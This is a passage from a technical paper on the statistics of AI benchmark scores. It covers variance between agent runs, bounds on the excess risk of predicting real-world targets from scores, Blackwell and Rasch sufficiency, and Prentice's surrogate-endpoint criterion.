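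*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) separated the variance between attempts at the same question from the variance between questions by having models answer each question 64 times. On the hardest level of GAIA, a test that calls for web searches and other tools, differences between attempts accounted for about 70% of the variance in GPT-4o's results but only 37% for GPT-5. GPT-5's score would still vary more from run to run, because its results had more total variance. GPT-4o solved only 6.6% of the questions, so its results varied little overall, while GPT-5 solved 44.2%. With 26 questions, these figures imply that the standard deviation of the score across runs is about 4 points for GPT-4o and 6 for GPT-5.

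### How much agents' scores vary

Other studies have measured this variation directly. *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2026) repeats a test in which models write calls to software tools. *cua-speedrun* (2026) reports repeated runs of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on OSWorld, where agents operate a desktop computer. *AgentSWE* (2026) reports repeated evaluations of a simple starter agent on five benchmarks.

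| Source | Test | Runs | Standard deviation between runs (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Tool calls, 150 questions, three models | 10 each | 0.2–0.8 |
| *AgentLens* | Coding, 32 scenarios, one model | 5 | 0.9 |
| Bjarnason and colleagues | SWE-bench Verified, 500 tasks, 12 set-ups | 10 each | 0.7–1.8 |
| *cua-speedrun* | OSWorld, 50 tasks, one model | 5 | 1.8 |
| *Accelerate Bench* | Speeding up programs, eight agents | 3 each | 0.6–3.9 |
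| *AgentSWE* | Five benchmarks, one agent | 4 or 5 each | 4.5–20.8 |

Chen and colleagues set randomness to zero and had their models write their tool calls in one response, so the runs had little opportunity to diverge. At most 2.7% of the questions ever changed between right and wrong. Bjarnason and colleagues also tried zero randomness, but their agents worked through many steps. In one example, two runs of the same model produced identical text for 93 tokens and then worded a sentence slightly differently. One run went on to search a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while the other searched a whole folder and solved the problem.

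The largest standard deviations probably come from tests with few tasks. In *AgentSWE*, the starter agent's score on Terminal-Bench had a standard deviation of 14.5 points. If tasks are independent and the agent either passes or fails each one, a test with that much variation can have at most about 12 tasks.

A standard deviation calculated from a handful of runs is uncertain. On OSWorld, GPT-6 Astra solved 42 of the 50 tasks in all five runs and six in none, and it failed each of the other two once. The standard deviation of its five total scores was 1.8, which matches both failures happening in the same run. If they had happened in different runs, it would have been 1.1. Wang recommends calculating the variance between runs separately for each question and averaging the results. In a simulation with 100 questions and five runs, the variance of this estimate was about 500 times smaller than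 that of an estimate from the five total scores.

Bjarnason and colleagues found a median standard deviation of 1.5 points on SWE-bench Verified. With that much noise, reliably detecting a true difference of 2 points takes about nine runs of each agent, and detecting a difference of 1 point takes 36. Larger differences are much easier to detect. In *Accelerate Bench*, the agents' average scores ranged from 12% to 36%, and only two or three of the 28 pairs of agents changed order from one round of runs to another.

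## Bounds on the excess risk

The linear decomposition assumes that the target rises in a straight line with capability, but many targets don't. For example, an agent may fail at nearly every long task until it can recover from its own mistakes, and then succeed at most of them.

Let θ be all the capabilities that the target depends on, and let m(θ) = E[Y|θ] be the average target result of models with those capabilities. The function m can have any shape. The only assumption the results below need about the score is that, among models with the same θ, it carries no information about the target result. Shared errors, such as those of an AI judge that grades both the benchmark and the target, violate this assumption.

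### An exact formula for squared error

The best prediction from the score is E[Y|X], and its risk is the average of Var(Y|X). Among models with the same score, the variance of the target splits into noise and differences in capability, as it did for all models together:

$$\text{Var}(Y \mid X) = E[\text{Var}(Y \mid \theta) \mid X] + \text{Var}(m(\theta) \mid X).$$

The assumption enters here, because it allows Var(Y|θ) and m(θ) to stand in for the variance and mean of Y given both θ and X. Averaging over X turns the first term on the right into E[Var(Y|θ)], which is the risk of someone who knows θ. Subtracting it leaves

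$$\text{excess risk} = E[\text{Var}(m(\theta) \mid X)].$$

The excess risk is therefore the average spread in expected target results among models with the same score. *Minimum Excess Risk in Bayesian Learning* (Xu and Raginsky, 2020) and *Lossless Transformations and Excess Risk Bounds in Statistical Inference* (Györfi, Linder and Walk, 2023) contain equivalent identities.

Suppose half the models with a certain benchmark score have capabilities that give them a 90% chance of passing a hospital pilot, and the other half have a 30% chance, so that 60% would pass overall. Someone who knows only the score forecasts 60% and has an expected squared error of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Someone who knows each model's capabilities forecasts 90% or 30% and has an expected squared error of (0.09 + 0.21)/2 = 0.15. The difference of 0.09 is the variance of two equally likely values, 90% and 30%.

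If all the parts of the linear example are normally distributed, it gives the numbers already derived. In that example, m(θ) = bG + T, where G is the shared factor and T is the target-specific ability. Given the score X, G has variance 0.30, and T keeps its full variance of 0.25 because X carries no information about it. The excess risk is therefore 0.60 × 0.30 + 0.25 = 0.43. If θ includes only G, T counts as noise and the excess risk is 0.18, so anyone who makes a claim about excess risk has to specify which capabilities θ includes.

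### A limit from the steepness of the target

Often one knows roughly how precisely a benchmark measures a capability but not the exact shape of m. Suppose θ is a single number and m changes by at most L per unit of θ. Take two models at random from those with the same score, with capabilities θ and θ′. The variance of any quantity is half the average squared difference between two independent draws of it, so

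$$\text{Var}(m(\theta) \mid X) = \tfrac12 E[(m(\theta) - m(\theta'))^2 \mid X] \le \tfrac12 L^2 E[(\theta - \theta')^2 \mid X] = L^2\,\text{Var}(\theta \mid X).$$

Averaging over X gives

$$\text{excess risk} \le L^2\,E[\text{Var}(\theta \mid X)].$$

With only G in θ, L² is 0.60 and the bound is exactly 0.18, because m is a straight line. Xu and Raginsky prove a similar bound that is twice as large. Their predictor draws one plausible value of θ and treats it as true, whereas the argument above uses the average over all plausible values.

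The bound gets worse as the target gets steeper. Suppose a model completes a task with probability Φ(cθ), where Φ is the S-shaped cumulative curve of the normal distribution and θ has mean 0 and variance 1. As before, the score leaves 30% of the variance in θ unexplained. A formula by Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Teacher Supervision, Fixed Representations and Calibration*, then gives the exact excess risk:

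$$\frac{1}{2\pi}\left[\arcsin\frac{c^2}{1+c^2} - \arcsin\frac{0.7\,c^2}{1+c^2}\right].$$

| Steepness c | Success rate one standard deviation above average | Excess risk with no score | Excess risk with the score | Upper bound from L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 69% | 0.032 | 0.010 | 0.012 |
| 1 | 84% | 0.083 | 0.026 | 0.048 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.148 | 0.053 | 0.191 |
| 4 | over 99.9% | 0.195 | 0.081 | 0.764 |

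For gradual targets, the bound is close to the actual excess risk. At a steepness of 2, it is already useless because it exceeds the excess risk of predicting without the score. Yet even in the last row, the score removes more than half of the excess risk. The bound fails because it treats the curve as if it were at its steepest everywhere, while a steep S-shaped curve is flat for most models.

### Forecasting with probabilities

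A forecaster can also give a probability distribution for the target. The usual loss is then −log q, as in text prediction, where q is now the probability (or probability density) that the forecast assigned to the actual result. With natural logarithms, this logarithmic loss is measured in nats.

The forecast with the lowest expected loss is the true distribution given what one knows. To see this, suppose the truth is p and the forecast is q. The expected loss of q exceeds that of p by

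$$D(p \,\|\, q) = E_p\left[\log\frac{p(Y)}{q(Y)}\right],$$

which is called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is never negative, and it is zero only when q and p agree. The best forecast from the score is therefore p(Y|X), and someone who knows the capabilities would use p(Y|θ). The difference in their expected losses is

$$E\left[\log\frac{p(Y \mid \theta)}{p(Y \mid X)}\right] = I(Y;\theta \mid X).$$

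This quantity is the conditional mutual information between the target and the capabilities given the score. It measures how much learning θ would improve the forecast of someone who already knows X. Xu and Raginsky prove the equality for a learner who has data but doesn't know the parameters of the process that produced them. A benchmark user is in the same position, with the score as the data and the capabilities as the parameters.

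In the pilot example, forecasting 60% for every model gives an average log loss of 0.673 nats. Forecasting 90% or 30%, depending on the model, gives 0.468 nats, so the excess risk of the 60% forecast is 0.205 nats.

In the linear example, the target has a variance of 0.58 given the score and 0.15 given all the capabilities. The average logarithmic loss for a normal distribution with variance v is ½ log(2πev), so the excess is

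$$\tfrac12 \log\frac{0.58}{0.15} \approx 0.68 \text{ nats}.$$

Someone who knew the capabilities would typically give the actual result about twice the probability density, since e^0.68 is about 2. If only G counts as a capability, the excess is 0.19 nats.

Mutual information also limits the excess risk under squared error. Xu and Raginsky show that if the target Y lies between −b and b, the excess is at most 2b² times the mutual information. Coding failure and success in the pilot as −½ and ½ gives a limit of 0.103, not far above the true excess of 0.09.

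### Losses between 0 and 1

A hospital that has to accept or reject a model cares about the cost of a wrong decision, which may not resemble squared error. For any loss that always lies between 0 and 1,

$$\text{excess risk} \le \sqrt{\tfrac12\,I(Y;\theta \mid X)}.$$

Györfi and colleagues prove this for transformations of data, and Xu and Raginsky for learning from data. Both proofs rest on the same trick. Let f(θ) be the best decision for someone who knows θ. Someone who knows only the score can imitate this person by drawing θ′ at random from the capabilities that models with that score have, and then making the decision f(θ′). The best decision from the score is at least as good as this imitation, so

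$$\text{excess risk} \le E[\ell(Y, f(\theta'))] - E[\ell(Y, f(\theta))].$$

Among models with the same score, the pairs (Y, θ) and (Y, θ′) differ only in that θ is the capabilities that produced the target result Y, while θ′ is independent of Y. The average of a function between 0 and 1 can't differ between two distributions by more than their total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. This distance is at most √(D/2) by Pinsker's inequality, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions. Here, D is the mutual information between Y and θ at that score. The square root is concave, so the average of √(D/2) over all scores is at most the square root of the average of D/2, which completes the proof.

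In the pilot, the hospital has a loss of 1 when it wrongly guesses whether a model will pass. If it knows only the score, it should always guess "pass", and it will be wrong 40% of the time. If it knew the capabilities, it would be wrong 20% of the time. The excess risk is therefore 0.20, which is below the bound of √(0.205/2), or 0.32.

The bound is much looser in the linear example. Suppose the task is to guess whether a model will be above average on the target. Guessing from the score is wrong for 27.6% of models and guessing from the capabilities is wrong for 12.7%, so the excess risk is 0.149. The bound of 0.58 is uninformative here, because even tossing a coin has an excess risk of only 0.373.

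| Step in the argument | Excess risk, or limit on it |
|---|---|
| Best guess from the score | 0.149 |
| Guess from a random draw of θ′ | 0.223 |
| Bound using only whether Y is above average (0.26 nats) | 0.36 |
| Bound using the exact value of Y (0.68 nats) | 0.58 |

Much of the slack comes from counting information that is irrelevant to the decision. The 0.68 nats include information that the capabilities provide about how far above average a model will be. Computing the information for the yes-or-no outcome alone removes that part, but some slack remains because Pinsker's inequality allows for the least favourable loss.

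The bound is more useful as a guarantee for someone who doesn't yet know what decisions a score will serve. Györfi and colleagues call a transformation universally δ-lossless if its excess risk is at most δ for every loss in a given class. For losses between 0 and 1, mutual information of at most 2δ² is enough. To guarantee an excess of at most 0.05 with this bound, the mutual information must be at most 0.005 nats. In the linear example, the risk under squared error would have to fall from 0.58 to about 0.1515, compared with 0.15 under perfect knowledge of the capabilities. Few benchmarks could meet this standard, but one that doesn't may still serve a particular decision well.

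The theorem of Györfi and colleagues also covers some unbounded losses, if extreme values are about as rare as under a bell curve. *Bounds on the Excess Minimum Risk via Generalized Information Divergence Measures* (Omanwar, Alajaji and Linder, 2025) extends the theorem to observations that are randomly degraded versions of the original, as benchmark scores are. It also replaces mutual information with other measures of the difference between distributions, some of which give tighter bounds in the paper's numerical examples.

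### Why a saturated test must lose information

Showing that a benchmark is a poor predictor requires a lower bound on the excess risk, because the true excess risk may be far below any upper bound. The van Trees inequality provides a lower bound for squared error.

The inequality depends on the Fisher information of the test, J(θ), which measures how sharply the distribution of scores changes as capability changes:

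$$J(\theta) = E\left[\left(\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta}\log p(X \mid \theta)\right)^2 \,\Big|\; \theta\right].$$

We assume that θ is a single number and that its density across the model population, p(θ), is smooth and falls to zero at both ends. If a small increase in capability hardly affects the scores, J(θ) is close to zero. The same calculation on p(θ) gives a number J₀, which is large when models differ little in θ.

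Let s be the derivative of log[p(X|θ)p(θ)] with respect to θ. For any prediction f(X), integration by parts gives

$$E[(m(\theta) - f(X))\,s] = -E[m'(\theta)],$$

where m′ is the slope of m. The average of s² is E[J(θ)] + J₀, because the two parts of s are uncorrelated. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that the square of an average product is at most the product of the average squares. Choosing f(X) to be the best prediction from the score therefore gives

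$$\text{excess risk} \ge \frac{(E[m'(\theta)])^2}{E[J(\theta)] + J_0}.$$

For the shared factor in the linear example, J₀ is 1, J is 0.70/0.30 and the squared slope is 0.60. The lower bound is therefore 0.18, which equals the upper bound. The score has no Fisher information about the target-specific ability, so the lower bound for that part is its full variance of 0.25.

Suppose a test has 500 questions, and the chance of a correct answer, p, follows the logistic curve used earlier for floors and ceilings. The test's Fisher information is 500p(1 − p), which shrinks as models approach a perfect score. Suppose also that capabilities are normally distributed with a standard deviation of half a unit, so J₀ is 4.

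| Accuracy of a model with average capability | Average Fisher information | Minimum share of the variance in capability that the score leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 118 | 3% |
| 80% | 80 | 5% |
| 95% | 26 | 13% |
| 99% | 5.6 | 42% |
| 99.9% | 0.6 | 88% |

If the target rises by an average of 20 points per unit of capability, no statistical method can use the test scores to bring the excess error (the square root of the excess risk) below 1.8 points when models average about 50% on the test, or below 6.5 points when they average about 99%. To be as informative at 99% as at 50%, the test would need about 21 times as many questions of the same kind, which is more than 10,000, though fewer would be enough if the questions were harder.

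The inequality can also give a bound near zero when the loss is large. This can happen when the target rises with capability in one range and falls in another, so that the average slope is near zero.

Xu and Raginsky left lower bounds as an open problem. *Rate-Distortion Analysis of Minimum Excess Risk in Bayesian Learning* (2021) approaches them through rate-distortion theory, which describes how accurately one can reconstruct a message from a limited amount of information. The same reasoning applies to a certificate that reports only whether a model passed. If capability is normally distributed, a report carrying I nats of information about it leaves at least a fraction e^(−2I) of the variance unexplained. A pass-or-fail result carries at most log 2, or about 0.69, nats, so it leaves at least a quarter of the variance unexplained. Setting the pass mark at the average leaves 36% unexplained.

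### The cost of fitting on few models

The bounds so far apply to the best possible use of a score. In practice, someone has to learn the relation between score and target from a limited number of models, and errors in the fitted line add to the risk.

Sudjianto and Burakov give an exact formula for least squares when all the variables are normally distributed with known averages. Suppose the best linear prediction from r scores has an excess risk of B, and the irreducible noise has variance σ². Fitting the r coefficients to n models gives an expected excess risk of

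$$B + \frac{r(\sigma^2 + B)}{n - r - 1}.$$

The second term contains B because capabilities that the scores don't measure act like noise when one fits the line. With one score and the numbers from the linear example, the excess is 0.43 + 0.58/(n − 2).

Usually the averages are unknown too. Estimating the height of the line adds 1/n times the residual variance, and estimating its slope adds (1 + 1/n)/(n − 3) times that variance. Together they make the fitting cost

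$$0.58 \times \frac{2(n-1)}{n(n-3)}.$$

| Models used to fit the line | Fitting cost | Risk of the fitted line | Risk of guessing the sample average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.46 | 1.04 | 1.20 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 0.73 | 1.10 |
| 20 | 0.06 | 0.64 | 1.05 |
| 50 | 0.02 | 0.60 | 1.02 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.59 | 1.01 |

With three models, the expected excess risk is infinite because their scores may be so close together that the slope of the line is almost arbitrary. With more than about 50 models, fitting a single line is a minor problem compared with the loss of 0.43 from using the score itself.

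These figures assume that the models are drawn independently from the population, but many leaderboard entries are not. In simulations by Sudjianto and Burakov, the formulas also understated the risk in small samples when extreme values were more common than under a normal distribution.

A developer might reduce the noise by using an AI judge instead of people to grade the target. Sudjianto and Burakov analyse the equivalent problem of training one model on the outputs of another, the teacher, and find that more data doesn't remove the teacher's systematic errors. Suppose the judge's grades leave a residual variance of 0.43 instead of 0.58, but the judge favours high-scoring models enough to make the line too steep by 0.1. This bias adds 0.1², or 0.01, to the risk however many models the judge grades. If the averages are known, the judge's grades give better predictions than human grades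 with fewer than 17 models, and worse predictions with more.

### Many noisy scores but few target results

Benchmark scores are usually available for many more models than target results are. Zhu, for example, had results on practical work for only 103 of 421 configurations. *Semi-Supervised Learning with Noisy Proxy Covariates* (Kim and Kim, 2026) studies whether the models without target results help when the scores contain measurement error.

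The method first uses the noisy scores of all N models to find the s main patterns in which models differ, and these patterns can be curved. It then fits the target to those patterns using the n models that have target results, with a penalty ξ on large coefficients.

The theorem requires several conditions:

- The noise in the target must average zero given both the true and the noisy scores, and very large values must be rare.
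- The method's measure of similarity between models must be bounded and must change smoothly with their scores.
- The importance of successive patterns must fall at least as fast as 1/j<sup>q</sup> for the j-th pattern, with q above 2, and the patterns themselves must be bounded and smooth.
- There must be a clear gap r in importance between the last pattern kept and the first one left out, and the errors in the estimated patterns must be small compared with it.
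- The best prediction function of the kind the method can fit must exist and must not be too irregular.

The expected squared error on a new model is then

$$\sigma_0^2 + \varepsilon^2 + O_P\!\left(s^{-q} + \frac{1}{r^2}\left(\frac1N + C\right) + \frac{s}{n} + \xi\right).$$

The symbol O<sub>P</sub> means that, with high probability, the remainder is at most some constant times the expression in brackets. The theorem doesn't give the constant.

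| Term | Source of error | Effect of more data |
|---|---|---|
| σ₀² | Variation in the target at given true scores | None |
| ε² | Relations that the method cannot represent | None |
| s<sup>−q</sup> | Patterns left out | Vanishes as more data allow more patterns |
| s/n | Coefficients fitted to few target results | Vanishes if n grows faster than s |
| 1/(r²N) | Patterns estimated from a finite number of models | Vanishes if N grows fast enough |
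| C/r² | Measurement error in the scores | More models don't remove it |
| ξ | Penalty on large coefficients | Vanishes if the user reduces it as data grow |

For benchmarks, σ₀² includes more than irreducible noise. The theorem compares the noisy score with the true score on the same benchmark, so it treats abilities that only the target needs as noise and leaves benchmark-specific skill in the true score. In the linear example, σ₀² would be 0.533, the risk of a perfectly reliable version of the benchmark. The measurement error the theorem covers is only the remaining 0.047 of the total risk of 0.58.

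Kim and Kim point out that a fixed amount of measurement error can also violate the theorem's conditions. The guarantee covers settings where C shrinks as the data grow, for example because newer results come from longer tests. Testing more models on the same short benchmark doesn't meet that condition.

In a simulation, Kim and Kim kept the number of labelled cases fixed and increased the total number of noisy cases from 100 to 1,000. With mild measurement error, the normalised prediction error fell from 0.091 to 0.057, close to the 0.053 achieved with error-free inputs. With four times as much measurement error, it fell only from 0.176 to 0.142.

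The theory can require an enormous number of models, N. If importance falls as 1/j³ and the gaps between patterns are regular, N has to grow faster than n to the power 11/4 for the error added by learning the patterns to become negligible. For n = 103, that power is about 340,000. This figure is only a rough indication because the constants are unknown, and Kim and Kim don't claim that every method would need so many models. But no leaderboard has close to that many, so with current data the theorem offers little assurance that the extra scores will improve predictions. Testing the predictions on models left out of the fitting is a better guide to whether they do.

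### Which quantities researchers can estimate

Researchers can estimate the total excess risk under squared error without observing θ. They measure the prediction error on models they did not use for fitting, then subtract the variance between repeated target results for the same model. The repeats must vary everything that counts as noise. If the target is performance with patients, each repeat needs different patients, not just another run of the same conversation. The estimate is also imprecise when there are few models. With 50 models and normally distributed errors, the estimate of the 0.58 risk in the linear example has a standard error of about 0.12.

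Separating the two loadings required additional tests, and so does splitting the excess risk into the 0.18 from the shared factor and the 0.25 from target-specific ability.

Data alone cannot establish the slope limit L, because no finite sample can rule out a jump in the target between two capability levels that have no models between them. Average slopes are easier to estimate, which favours the Fisher-information bound. For a test made of questions, a statistical model of how success on each question depends on capability gives an estimate of J(θ). J₀ depends on the detailed shape of the capability distribution, which is hard to estimate from a few dozen models. Assuming a normal distribution gives the smallest J₀ for a given variance, and so may put the lower bound too high.

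Mutual information has the same difficulty. Under joint normality, it can be calculated from the two variances, as in the 0.68 nats above. Without that assumption, estimating it requires data on θ. Linder, Györfi and Walk show how to estimate the excess risk of using only some of the features in a classification problem when all of them are observed. The estimate's convergence rate doesn't get worse as the number of features grows. Their method could test whether dropping a benchmark from a collection loses anything, but it can't measure what the whole collection misses, because nobody observes the latent capabilities.

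## When a benchmark score is sufficient for the target

The excess risk is zero when the score is sufficient, which means that, among models with the same score, knowing their capabilities would not change the forecast of the target:

$$p(Y \mid X, \theta) = p(Y \mid X).$$

In the linear model, the excess risk is b²(1 − a²) plus the variance of T, the target-specific part. Neither term can be negative, so the score is sufficient only when both are zero. This means T must be absent, and either the score measures the shared factor G perfectly (a = 1) or the target doesn't depend on G (b = 0). If b = 0, the target is pure noise, and every score is sufficient because there is nothing to predict. Otherwise the score has to determine bG + T, which is everything predictable about the target.

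A score can be sufficient even when the target is noisy. In the running example, a sufficient score would have an R² of 0.85, but if 90% of the target's variance were noise, its R² would be only 0.10. So R² is evidence about sufficiency only when one also knows the highest R² that the target's reliability allows.

If the target depends on ability, a score from a finite number of questions is almost never exactly sufficient, because it contains measurement error. In practice, what matters is which decisions this makes worse.

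### Blackwell's comparison

At least one decision suffers whenever a score is not sufficient. This follows from the statistician David Blackwell's work on "experiments", meaning observations whose probabilities depend on an unknown state of the world. *Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1951) calls one experiment sufficient for another if a person could imitate the second by randomly scrambling the result of the first, without looking at the state. Someone with the first experiment can therefore do at least as well in every decision as someone with only the second.

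Conversely, an experiment that is at least as good as another for every decision can always imitate the other. Blackwell proved this for two possible states. Sherman and Stein proved it for experiments with a finite number of outcomes, and Blackwell's *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953) removed that restriction.

*Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) gives a geometric proof. Each strategy available to someone using the first experiment sets the chance of each action in each state, and together these strategies form a convex set. If no scrambling of the first experiment imitates the second, the second allows some strategy outside this set, and a flat surface separates that strategy from the set. Using the surface's coefficients as the payoffs for each action in each state gives a decision in which the second experiment does strictly better.

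If a benchmark score is connected to the target result only through the capabilities θ, the score is a scrambled version of θ. Someone who knows θ can then make decisions that depend on the target result at least as well as someone who knows only the score. Unless the score is sufficient for the target, no scrambling of it can match the information θ gives about the target, so knowing only the score is worse than knowing θ for at least one decision. *Conformal Prediction = Bayes?* (Datta, Polson and colleagues, 2025) uses the same argument to show that a summary of data that isn't sufficient does worse in some decision even when losses are bounded.

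Other decisions may not suffer at all. In the earlier example of a hospital pilot, half the models with a certain score had a 90% chance of passing and the other half had a 30% chance. The hospital's decision depends on the lowest chance it will accept:

| Lowest acceptable chance of passing | Decision from the score (60%) | Decision from the capabilities | Does the score lose anything? |
|---|---|---|---|
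| 20% | Accept all | Accept all | No |
| 50% | Accept all | Accept only the 90% models | Yes |
| 80% | Reject all | Accept only the 90% models | Yes |
| 95% | Reject all | Reject all | No |

Two benchmarks often can't be ranked in this way, because neither is a scrambled version of the other. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) therefore describes Blackwell's ordering as partial. For a target with two outcomes, the comparison depends only on the two kinds of error. One benchmark might pass half of the good models and none of the bad ones, while another passes all of the good models and half of the bad ones. A hospital that can't tolerate a bad model should use the stricter benchmark, while a company drawing up a shortlist for further testing should use the more lenient one.

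### Sufficient for an ability or for a target

Statisticians also call a summary sufficient if it keeps all the information that the data contain about some parameter. The best-known example in testing comes from the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. In his model, a test-taker with ability θ answers question j, which has difficulty β<sub>j</sub>, correctly with probability

$$\frac{e^{\theta - \beta_j}}{1 + e^{\theta - \beta_j}}.$$

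Truong and Koyejo (2025), in *AI Measurement Science*, prove that the number of correct answers, S, is sufficient for θ. Write y<sub>j</sub> = 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The probability of a whole answer sheet is then

$$\frac{e^{\theta S}\; e^{-\sum_j y_j \beta_j}}{\prod_j \left(1 + e^{\theta - \beta_j}\right)}.$$

The answers and θ appear together only in the factor e<sup>θS</sup>. Answer sheets with the same S share this factor, so their relative probabilities don't depend on θ. For example, suppose a model gets exactly one of two questions right, and their difficulties are −1 and 1. The model is e², or about 7.4, times as likely to have solved the easier question as the harder one. This ratio is the same for weak and strong models, so knowing which question the model solved adds no information about its ability.

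Rasch's model assumes that all questions separate weak test-takers from strong ones equally well. If some questions separate them better than others, those questions should count for more, and an unweighted total loses information. Truong and Koyejo advise checking that the Rasch model fits before trusting an overall benchmark score.

Even a perfect fit wouldn't make S sufficient for a target. The theorem compares S with the complete answer sheet, but sufficiency for a target depends on how S compares with the capabilities themselves. The total on a 20-question test can be as informative as the answer sheet and still measure ability poorly. More questions would fix that, but they wouldn't reveal an ability that the test doesn't require.

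The theorem provides a check on the questions. If the questions are equally sharp and the answers depend only on θ and chance, the individual answers add no information about the target beyond S. So if results on particular questions improve a prediction that already uses S, either the questions differ in sharpness or they require more than one ability.

### When less than full sufficiency is enough

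Predicting only the average target result requires E[Y | X, θ] = E[Y | X]. The excess risk under squared error is then zero, because models with the same score have the same expected result. Their results may still vary by different amounts. One agent might complete about 60 tasks in every batch of 100, while another completes all 100 in half of the batches and only 20 in the rest. A score that predicts 60 for both is right about the average but does not show the second agent's risk of a bad batch. For a pass-or-fail target, the condition on the mean is the same as full sufficiency, because the chance of passing determines the whole distribution. *The comparative statics of persuasion* (2022) compares sources of information for people who care only about the mean. A source that is better in Blackwell's sense is also better for them.

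A buyer choosing the best of several models needs the score to rank them correctly. In a fixed population, a score that always did this would also determine the expected target result, because two models with different expected results could never have the same score. But the buyer doesn't need to know how scores translate into target results, and the ranking usually only has to be right when the models differ enough to matter.

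A threshold decision can require much less. In this invented example, equal numbers of models get each of three benchmark scores, and half of the models at each score have a target-specific skill that the others lack:

| Benchmark score | Target success without the skill | Target success with the skill | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30% | 50% | 40% |
| 75% | 45% | 65% | 55% |
| 90% | 75% | 95% | 85% |

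The score is not sufficient, because predictions from it miss each model's true success rate by 10 points. It also doesn't always order the models correctly. A model that scores 60% can succeed more often on the target (50%) than a model that scores 75% (45%). But a company that requires a success rate of at least 70% can accept every model that scores 90% and reject the rest without a mistake. If it required 80%, half of the models scoring 90% would fall short.

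When scores and abilities follow bell curves, some models always fall on the wrong side of a threshold, but this rarely happens to models that score far from it. In the running example, a model that scores two standard deviations above average on the benchmark has a 98% chance of an above-average expected result on the target. For a model only a quarter of a standard deviation above average, the chance is 60%.

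### Testing whether anything else helps

A simple test is to predict the target from the score, then see whether the prediction improves when you add another fact about the models, such as their size, release date or results on another benchmark. If the score is sufficient, adding this fact can't improve the best possible prediction unless the fact shares errors with the target. An improvement on models left out of the fitting is therefore evidence against sufficiency. The study of translated MMLU used a related test, which checked whether the benchmark added anything to model size and a reading score.

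Finding no improvement is weaker evidence, because the added variable may have nothing to do with the missing ability, or there may be too few models to detect an improvement. At the usual 5% significance level, a study needs about 30 models for an 80% chance of detecting a partial correlation of 0.5, and about 195 for a partial correlation of 0.2.

An improvement in prediction from adding a variable can also mislead. If the benchmark score is noisy, the variable may help only because it gives more information about the same ability. Suppose a target depends only on G, which accounts for 60% of its variance, and a benchmark measures G with a reliability of 0.70. Model size correlates at 0.6 with G and has no other connection to the target.

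| Reliability of the benchmark | R² from the score | R² from score and size | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.420 | 0.446 | 0.026 |
| 0.90 | 0.540 | 0.543 | 0.003 |
| 1.00 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0 |

The noisy score is insufficient on its own, so someone making predictions should also include model size. But this doesn't mean that the target needs an ability the benchmark doesn't test. A longer version of the benchmark can distinguish measurement error from a missing ability, because the contribution of model size shrinks towards zero if measurement error was the only problem.

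A prediction method that is too simple can make a redundant variable look useful. *Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information* (Liang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a score is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1. The chance of success is 50% when the score is 0 and 73% when it is −1 or 1. A standard logistic regression on the score can't fit a probability that falls and then rises, so its best prediction is the average of 65% for every score. Adding the square of the score improves the log loss by 0.026 nats, even though the square adds no information to the score. Release date may likewise seem to help predict a target only because the analyst fitted a straight line to a curved relationship.

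More flexible methods can fail too. Liang and colleagues studied whether measurements of an image-recognition network's internal activity help predict its mistakes once its confidence is known. They replaced the real record of mistakes with a simulated one that depended only on confidence, so the internal measurements could add no information about the mistakes. In 308 of 600 tests with a small neural network, the measurements still appeared to improve the predictions.

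The false improvements arose because the software kept the saved copy of the neural network with the best accuracy, although the comparison used log loss. This left the predictor that lacked the internal measurements poorly fitted. In a controlled version of the experiment, choosing the copy by log loss reduced the false improvements from 50 out of 120 to none.

However, the corrected comparison was not sensitive. When Liang and colleagues added a real signal of about 0.005 nats, the comparison missed it in all 40 trials. Another test detected it in 21 of the 40. That test repeatedly shuffles the extra variable while roughly preserving its relationship to what is already known, then checks whether the real values predict better than the shuffled ones. For benchmarks, this would mostly mean swapping model sizes between models with similar scores.

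### Prentice's criterion

Medical researchers often want to judge a treatment without waiting years to see which patients survive, so they use a surrogate endpoint, such as whether tumours disappear. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a stricter requirement than correlation. A test of whether the treatment affects the surrogate should also be a valid test of whether it affects the true endpoint. His main criterion for this is that, among patients with the same surrogate results, the rate of the true endpoint must not depend on the treatment. In the notation used here,

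$$p(Y \mid X, \text{treatment}) = p(Y \mid X).$$

The surrogate must also help predict the true endpoint. A cancer treatment can violate the main criterion if it has life-threatening side effects, because those affect survival without acting through the tumour.

For a benchmark, the treatment is a change in how a developer builds models. The score has to capture the effect of that change on the target, but not every capability the target depends on. It may therefore meet the criterion for one change but not for another. Prentice suggests that blood pressure might be a good surrogate for heart disease when comparing drugs that lower blood pressure, but probably not when comparing drugs that lower cholesterol.

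Accurate predictions across existing models don't establish that a benchmark score is sufficient for the target. Suppose all current models have had the same amount of practice with multiple-choice questions and differ only in a capability, G, which the benchmark measures almost perfectly. If the target depends only on G, the score is practically sufficient among these models. A developer might then train a new model intensively on the multiple-choice format, which would raise its score but not its performance on the target. The developer could not have learned this from the earlier models' results, because none of those models had that training. To find out, the developer would have to measure both the score and performance on the target, with and without the training.

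Even trial data may not show whether a surrogate is sufficient. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* warns that a surrogate can meet Prentice's criteria without being on the causal path, because other factors may influence both the surrogate and the final outcome. In the "surrogate paradox", a treatment harms patients even though it improves a surrogate associated with better outcomes. Molenberghs et al. (2002) note that the criteria are equivalent to Prentice's definition only for binary endpoints. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* describes the criteria as conceptually important but of limited practical use.

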